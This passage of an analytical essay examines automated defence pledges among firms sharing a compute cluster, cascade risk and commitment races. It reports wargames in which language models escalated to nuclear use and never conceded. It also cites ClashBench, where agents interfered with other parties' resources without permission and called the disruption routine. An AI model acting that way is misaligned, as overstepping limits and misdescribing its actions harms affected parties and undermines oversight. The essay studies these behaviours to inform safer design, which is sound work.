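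A *graduated response* fixes the second problem. The module could immediately freeze the accused firm's files, so that the firm could use them but not move them, and lock the firm out a day later. An innocent firm would suffer a day's inconvenience. However, if the later steps needed the directors' approval, the challenger would expect only the freeze and might accept that to get the processors.

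*Expiry* should depend on how quickly the thief's losses build up. If a lockout would cost the thief $200,000 over a week, spread evenly, a one-day lockout would cost it about $29,000, and the seizure would still be profitable. A two-day lockout would cost it about $57,000, slightly more than it gained. The response should therefore last at least two days and renew itself for as long as the records show a seizure.

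*Human confirmation* can preserve considerable deterrence. With two independent checks, the module catches 98 per cent of real attacks. The person confirming them could wrongly refuse to act on as many as 59 per cent of those, and the challenger would still face the defender 40 per cent of the time. But a director who saves money by refusing may refuse every time. The firm could give the decision to somebody who doesn't pay for the lockout, such as the manager of the cluster. It could also let the response go ahead unless that person vetoes it, so that failing to answer wouldn't block it.

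*Cancellation by joint consent* means that the defender can stop only if the protégé agrees. In the running example, the protégé gets 0.8 on average from a fight in which the defender helps and 0.3 if it fights alone, so it would want at least 0.5 to release the defender. The challenger would get only 0.5 from fighting the protégé alone, so giving that up would leave it with nothing. Even if the defender contributed the 0.15 it saved by staying out, the challenger would have at most 0.15, half of what it has in peace. The challenger therefore cannot profit by attacking and then buying the defender's release, though it might be able to threaten the protégé into agreeing.

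Joint consent is less reliable when the alarm is false. The protégé gets more from a defended fight than from peace, so it might refuse to call off a mistaken response, or demand payment first. To discourage this, the protégé could forfeit a deposit if it withheld consent and an independent investigator later found that no attack took place.

A pledge needs more room for correction when nobody can undo the response, as with a missile strike. In the American "flash crash" of 2010, by contrast, automated trading wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in minutes, but the market recovered. The storage firm can restore an account it has locked by mistake and pay compensation, so it can automate most of the lockout.

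### Letting a language model decide

The storage firm might leave the final decision to a general agent, which could weigh evidence that a script would ignore and wouldn't itself save money by refusing to respond. Wargame experiments give some idea of how language models behave in a crisis, but they have mostly put the models in charge of states already in a dispute.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each player announced an intention and chose an action before seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the intention, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

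The models rarely backed down. None of them chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time. An agent that behaves this way would be a doubtful choice for calling off a mistaken response.

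Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice led to it, once after the model chose a final nuclear warning and once after it chose an expanded nuclear campaign. The models had already escalated so far that they had little margin for error.

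The same model could behave very differently under time pressure. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios they came with. Still, a firm that tested its agent without time pressure might learn little about what the agent would do with an hour left to stop a seizure.

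Payne concludes that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, which would be a drawback of making pledges more believable. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from three games in which a model played against itself. Two copies of Claude, which opponents generally found credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2, also rated highly credible, played for 40 turns, and two copies of Gemini, with low credibility, reached nuclear use on the first turn.

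Other experiments suggest that escalation depends heavily on the choice of model and the wording of its task. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame in which five models controlled eight simulated countries over a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. The paper also reports that, in scenarios that included intervention and alliances, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when playing the United States.

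*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game in which two fictional countries compete for a resource, and varied only the language of the prompt. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A defender's agent might likewise respond to a seizure in a test but refuse when asked to respond to a real one, or the reverse.

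None of these games had a defender that had bound itself to help a third party, and newer models have since replaced the ones Payne used. His models played imaginary leaders, some of them told to be unpredictable, and nobody suffered if they chose badly. The accidents in his games may be the most useful part for designing a pledge. Players saw an opponent's action but not whether it was intended. A storage firm whose module misfired, however, could publish the module's records to show the innocent firm what went wrong.

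## Testing several pledges together for escalation

Other firms may have joined the fight, because their own pledges required it, before the storage firm publishes its records. Hammond and colleagues warn that a few agents could set off commitments that cascade through a network and do far more damage than anyone planned. Each pledge in such a chain can be purely defensive and may look harmless to someone who inspects it on its own.

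Suppose five firms share the cluster. Firm A wants firm B's processors. Firm C runs the storage and has promised to defend B. Firm D supplies the network connections and has promised to defend A, its largest customer. Firm E handles payments and has promised to defend C. Each defender has pledged, in the same words, to withdraw its services from anyone who acts against the firm it protects. This wording is broader than firm C's original announcement.

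```
A seizes B's processors
    C, defending B, cuts off A's storage
        D, defending A, cuts off C's network connection
            E, defending C, stops D's payments
```

Four of the five firms have now lost something, although the dispute was about a week's use of B's processors. Nobody broke a promise or got the facts wrong. The dispute spread because C's response to the seizure counts as an attack under D's pledge, and D's response counts as one under E's. The same wording can also protect an aggressor. If B attacked A, D would act against B, and C would then have to defend B.

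The first step can happen without any principal deciding to be hostile. *ClashBench* (2026) put AI agents in conflicts over resources that another party was already using. In the default condition, the agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs. They had recognised it in 77.7 per cent of the runs in which they deliberately interfered, so recognising a conflict often didn't stop them. They frequently told the user about the conflict but went ahead without permission, and sometimes described the disruption as routine or reversible. In one case, the coding agent Claude Code refused to stop the other program without authorisation, while another coding agent, OpenCode, sent that program a signal to terminate. Firm A's agent could start the whole chain by interfering in the same way. A false trigger in C's module could also start it.

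### A measure of spread

A simple way to judge a set of pledges is by R, the average number of further entries that each entry causes. C's entry causes R more on average, and each of those causes R more, so the expected total, including C's, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + .... If R is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − R), which is 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. If R is 1 or above, the sum has no limit and a fight can spread through the whole network.

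R depends on how many pledges an entry triggers and how often defenders carry them out. If an entry triggers 1.25 pledges on average (an invented figure) and defenders carry out each with probability q, then R is 1.25 × q. In the running example, a pledge that applied whoever started the fight could restrain both disputants only if q was between 0.4 and 0.8. As q rises across that range, R rises from 0.5 to 1, and the expected number of entries grows from two without limit.

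The poor record of states therefore has a benefit, because broken promises stop some chains. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that allies honoured about 41 per cent of the defence pacts tested in war. With 1.25 pledges per entry, that gives an R of 0.51 and about two entries per fight. If the same pledges were perfectly reliable, R would be 1.25. Making every pledge more believable, which is the main attraction of AI pledges, also removes this benefit.

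Most fights can be much smaller than the average. Suppose each entry causes two more with probability 0.45 and otherwise causes none, so that R is 0.9. More than half of all fights end after the first entry, but a few enormous ones bring the average up to 10 entries. A network could therefore go through several small disputes before anyone saw how dangerous it was. The formula also assumes that R stays the same as a fight spreads and that there are always more firms to join. But in the five-firm case, at most three firms can enter after A attacks B.

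### Fewer fights but larger ones

Pledges that spread fights may still be worth having if they prevent enough of them. Suppose that without pledges, a fight starts in 5 per cent of disputes and leads to two entries on average, because some firms join anyway. With the pledges, a fight starts in 1 per cent of disputes but leads to 20 entries on average. The expected number of entries per dispute doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the pledges prevent four out of five fights.

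The pledges would break even only if the larger fights averaged no more than 10 entries, which means an R of 0.9. An average of 20 means an R of 0.95. The case for the pledges would therefore depend on a difference of 0.05 in R, which nobody could measure that precisely before a large fight had happened. Counting entries also treats a fight among 20 firms as ten times as bad as a fight between two, but it may be much worse than that if the cluster stops working altogether.

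The prospect of a large fight should deter a challenger, but the drop from 5 per cent to 1 already includes that effect, which does not prevent false triggers. Some firms will also join on the challenger's side. If C knows that D will cut off C's network connection, defending B costs C more than the $30,000 in lost fees, so C needs a larger deposit to bind it. A can read D's pledge, so it has more reason to think that C will stay out.

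### Whether 1914 is a good analogy

The usual historical warning about chains of pledges is the First World War, when a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew into a war among the great powers. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that when several powers are about equally strong, each depends so much on its allies that it has to follow them into war. If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to march too or risk being alone in the middle of Europe. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this problem chain-ganging, after chained prisoners who all fall off a cliff when one stumbles.

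Christensen and Snyder noticed that Waltz's theory also predicts the opposite mistake, *buck-passing*, in which each state leaves the fighting to others. Waltz used this to explain the slow response to Hitler. To predict which mistake states will make, Christensen and Snyder also consider what leaders believed about attack and defence, beliefs that were almost exactly wrong before both world wars. Before 1914, most leaders expected attackers to win quickly. An ally might be beaten before help arrived, so they promised to fight immediately and with full force, whatever had caused the war. After four years in the trenches, their successors expected attacks to be slow and bring heavy losses, so they thought they could safely wait.

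Germany's war plan shows how this spread the fighting. The elder Moltke, when chief of the German General Staff, had planned a limited attack on Russia while German troops stayed on the defensive against France, which might have confined a war to Eastern Europe. Schlieffen, a later chief, thought France would break through those defences, so he planned to defeat France first. Any war in the east would then involve France immediately. The plan also left few German troops facing Russia, which made Germany more dependent on Austria-Hungary.

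France had come to fear being abandoned more than being dragged into a war. In November 1912, Russia was short of supplies and wanted an excuse not to fight for Serbia. Christensen and Snyder quote the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that the Russians repeatedly tried to make the French leader, Poincaré, say he would not support them. Poincaré told their ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too.

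*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (Tierney, 2011) argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the First World War to break out. It draws partly on research about how allies restrain one another. Christensen and Snyder replied in the same issue of the journal with *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*. They said they had never tried to explain why the war began, only why it spread across the continent.

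For a set of AI pledges, the two questions are how likely a first fight is and how large R is. Tierney's criticism mainly concerns the first question, so 1914 can still serve as a warning about R. His point about restraint also matters, because an ally can hold back a reckless partner only if it might stay out of the fight. A defender with an automatic pledge can't threaten to stay out unless the pledge excludes fights its protégé started.

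The war also spread for reasons other than alliances. *The ConflictSpace of Cataclysm*, by Vasquez, Diehl and colleagues, found that alliances, rivalries and territorial disputes all became denser between 1900 and the end of 1913, making a war more likely to spread. Vasquez (2018) lists six ways it spread, including through shared borders, economic dependence and opportunity. *A Relational Geography of War* finds that whether a state joined depended partly on its position in geographical and social networks. An R calculated only from pledges would miss the firms that join for other reasons, such as a competitor that sees a chance to take C's customers.

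Most wars have spread less than that one. According to *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014), 40 per cent of the wars between 1823 and 2003 that caused more than 1,000 casualties involved more than two countries, so no third country joined the other 60 per cent.

A network of AI pledges differs from the alliances of 1914 mainly in why members join a conflict. In Waltz's account, the great powers followed their allies because an ally's defeat would have ruined them, and they could still reconsider, whereas a scripted module joins because its code requires it, even if its owner has nothing at stake. Speed may make AI systems more like the leaders of 1914, although this is an inference from Christensen and Snyder's theory. If a challenger can copy everything of value within a second, waiting really is dangerous, and designers will want immediate, unconditional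 pledges.

### Racing to commit

A defender could avoid many dangerous chains by reading everyone else's pledges before writing its own. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains why a defender might not wait. He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a believable threat unless its reputation matters enough. Whoever commits first can therefore coerce the others. An agent is second if it learns of another's commitment before making its own, almost regardless of when each commitment was made.

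A commitment race rewards agents for committing before they have thought things through, so their commitments can clash. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two advanced AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them but define bullying differently. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

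Two standard formulas for fair division can give different answers. Nash's maximises the product of what the parties gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose firms A and B are dividing 12 spare processors, each worth the same to either firm, and B has work for only six. Nash's formula gives them six each. A could get at most 12 and B at most six, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's formula gives A eight and B four. If A has bound itself to fight for eight and B to fight for six, their demands add up to 14, and they fight even though each demands only its fair share under one of the formulas.

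Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system might make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure to commit early works against the wish to think longer. The system may therefore commit while it is still less wise than its designers. He also responds to the objection that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. An AI system, he says, could bind itself by changing its code, might find it easier to convince others, and might care less about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is big, and describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

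The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda treats the race as a game of Chicken. Suppose two firms want a contract worth 1. If only one threatens the other, it gets the contract. If neither does, they share it equally. If both do, they carry out their threats and each loses 1. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each makes a threat one time in three, both carry out their threats one time in nine, and each gets a third on average. The agenda suggests that each firm instead commit to carry out its threat only if the other refuses an equal split, which would leave both better off. It notes that this fails if the parties calculate the right split differently, as A and B did with the processors, and suggests committing to a bargaining procedure with several rounds of offers instead.

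*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) allows two agents to make commitments gradually. Before time T, each agent can commit to limits on the program it will use later, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare, for example by thinking longer. T is the moment when both know which single program the other has settled on. They then report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If not, each carries out its fallback, which could be a fight.

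In this model, an agent has options besides making a rigid demand or surrendering. It can make a partial commitment early, such as handing later decisions to a successor trained to bargain impartially, and choose its final program once it knows more. It may also refuse to look at the other agent's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. DiGiovanni calls this risky because the other agent might do the same. A challenger facing a defence pledge might therefore choose not to read C's program and attack anyway.

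Researchers analyze the program games described earlier by looking for equilibria, but DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach one. He does assume that all commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information, and that only two agents interact at a time. His model can describe the clash between A and B or between A and C, but not D joining because of what C did to A. Nobody seems to have published an extension that covers this case.

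### Softening the clash

Parties whose pledges might clash could agree beforehand to make a clash less destructive. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements*, which Lin and colleagues describe as restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed not to harm any party. The parties keep their original demands but replace each possible bad outcome with one that is at least as good for everybody, so they don't have to agree on which demand is fair or predict who would win.

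In the running example, a fight without the defender gives the challenger 0.5 and the protégé 0.3 on average, and destroys 0.2. If they instead drew lots for the good, with the challenger keeping the 60 per cent chance it has in the fight, the challenger would average 0.6 and the protégé 0.4. If the defender was going to intervene, the lottery would give the challenger the 10 per cent chance it would have in that fight, and the defender would avoid the 0.25 it would lose by intervening. DiGiovanni mentions a way to build this into code, which is to put the ordinary commitments inside a "renegotiation wrapper" that applies only when they conflict.

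The improvement is safe only if the softer outcome doesn't change what the parties demand, because otherwise it weakens deterrence. A challenger that expects a lottery gets 0.6 − 0.5q on average from an attack, so deterring it takes a q of 0.6 instead of 0.4. If the pledge applies no matter who starts the fight, the protégé also gains by provoking one once q exceeds 0.6, so the safe range for q shrinks from 0.4–0.8 to the single value 0.6. Removing only half of the damage would leave a range of 0.5–0.7.

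To avoid this, each program must decide whether to attack as if the fight would be real. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes an earlier idea with the same difficulty, called a *surrogate goal*. The target of a threat adopts an extra goal that it doesn't truly care about and that is slightly easier to threaten. A threatener then aims at the extra goal, and the target loses nothing important if the threatener carries out the threat. This works only if the target gives in about as often as before and the threatener believes that it will. A target might also protect its surrogate with another surrogate, and end up giving away more and more.

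Softening has another advantage in a network of pledges, which the two-party theory doesn't cover. If A and B settle their clash by lottery, C doesn't cut anyone off, so D and E have nothing to respond to.

### Remedies that readable pledges allow

Firms with scripted modules can simulate their pledges together before adopting them, which governments could not do with their alliances in 1914. With five firms, there are only 20 combinations of a first attacker and a victim to test. The table gives the results for the three pledges described above, and for a larger set in which A also promises to defend D and B promises to defend E. These results hold if every pledge works, each firm enters a fight only once, and victims don't strike back themselves.

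| Pledges in force | Attacks that meet a defender | Total entries in the 20 cases | Attacks that draw in all five firms | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pledges | 9 | 14 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Five pledges | 15 | 33 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Five pledges, at most two entries per fight | 15 | 27 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Five pledges that exclude responses under another pledge | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The two extra pledges protect firms against six more attacks, but the number of attacks that end with everybody fighting rises from one to six. Whoever wrote those two pledges would probably not have noticed this increase by reading them. Even with all five pledges, nobody defends the victim in five of the attacks, because the attacker is the firm that promised to do so.

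*Simulation before adoption* barely weakens deterrence if the pledges are already public, but a challenger can run the same simulation to look for attacks that nobody will answer. Simulation also gets harder as the number of firms grows. A computer can quickly test all 9,900 pairs of attacker and victim among a hundred firms, but combinations of simultaneous attacks soon become too numerous to test. If general agents make the decisions, a simulation only samples their behaviour, and they may notice that they are in one. The simulation also treats the list of pledges as fixed. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* calls a network "war-stable" only after considering states' incentives to form and drop alliances as well as to attack, and firms would have such incentives too.

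*Excluding entries made under another pledge* is the most effective remedy in the table. D's pledge would no longer cover what C does to A in defence of B, so the fight would stop spreading after C enters. This would also deter the first attacker better, because A can't count on D's help and C has less to fear from helping B.

The exclusion lets a challenger disguise an attack as a response. A could promise to defend D, have D stage a quarrel with B, and then seize B's processors while claiming to defend D, and C's module would not act. The exclusion should therefore apply only if independent records confirm the original attack and the response stays within a published limit. In the running example, if the defender recognises 90 per cent of undisguised attacks, the disguise must fail at least 44 per cent of the time to deter the challenger. The exclusion also removes some protection from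 innocent firms. If C cuts off A over a seizure that never happened, D cannot help A until it knows that C was mistaken.

A *public register* would list every pledge with its trigger, limits and expiry date, so that a firm could calculate R before adding another. Hammond and colleagues recommend unique identifiers for AI agents so that others can track their reputations. The register would need these identifiers too, because otherwise a firm could hide a pledge by making it through a new agent. If one pledge in five were still missing from the register and the listed pledges gave an R of 0.8, the true figure would probably be about 1. The register would also need constant updating, because an AI system's pledges can change overnight, and even alliances between states had only about a 70 per cent chance of surviving another five years between 1816 and 1950.

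A register removes the deterrence that comes from doubt. A firm that nobody has promised to defend may be safe now because challengers think somebody might help it. The register would show them that nobody is obliged to. A register could also start a race to make the earliest entry. A month's delay before each new pledge takes effect would give everyone time to test it and object, but a challenger could attack during that month, as it could before any pledge it knows is coming.

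*Caps on total response* limit the damage even if R is high. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting how many agents may interact in the most important systems, and enforcing a pause when behaviour crosses some threshold, as happened to trading in the flash crash of 2010. For the five firms, a cap could stop all responses once the challenger had lost a fixed amount. A gains $50,000 from the seizure, so a cap of $100,000 deters it if the chance of a response is 60 per cent, because it expects to lose $60,000. At 40 per cent it expects to lose only $40,000, so it still profits from the seizure. A challenger that values the processors at more than $100,000 could accept the full loss and still gain. The cap should therefore rise with the size of the seizure. It should also apply to each attack separately, so that a challenger that has already reached the limit can't seize a second firm's processors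 without losing any more.
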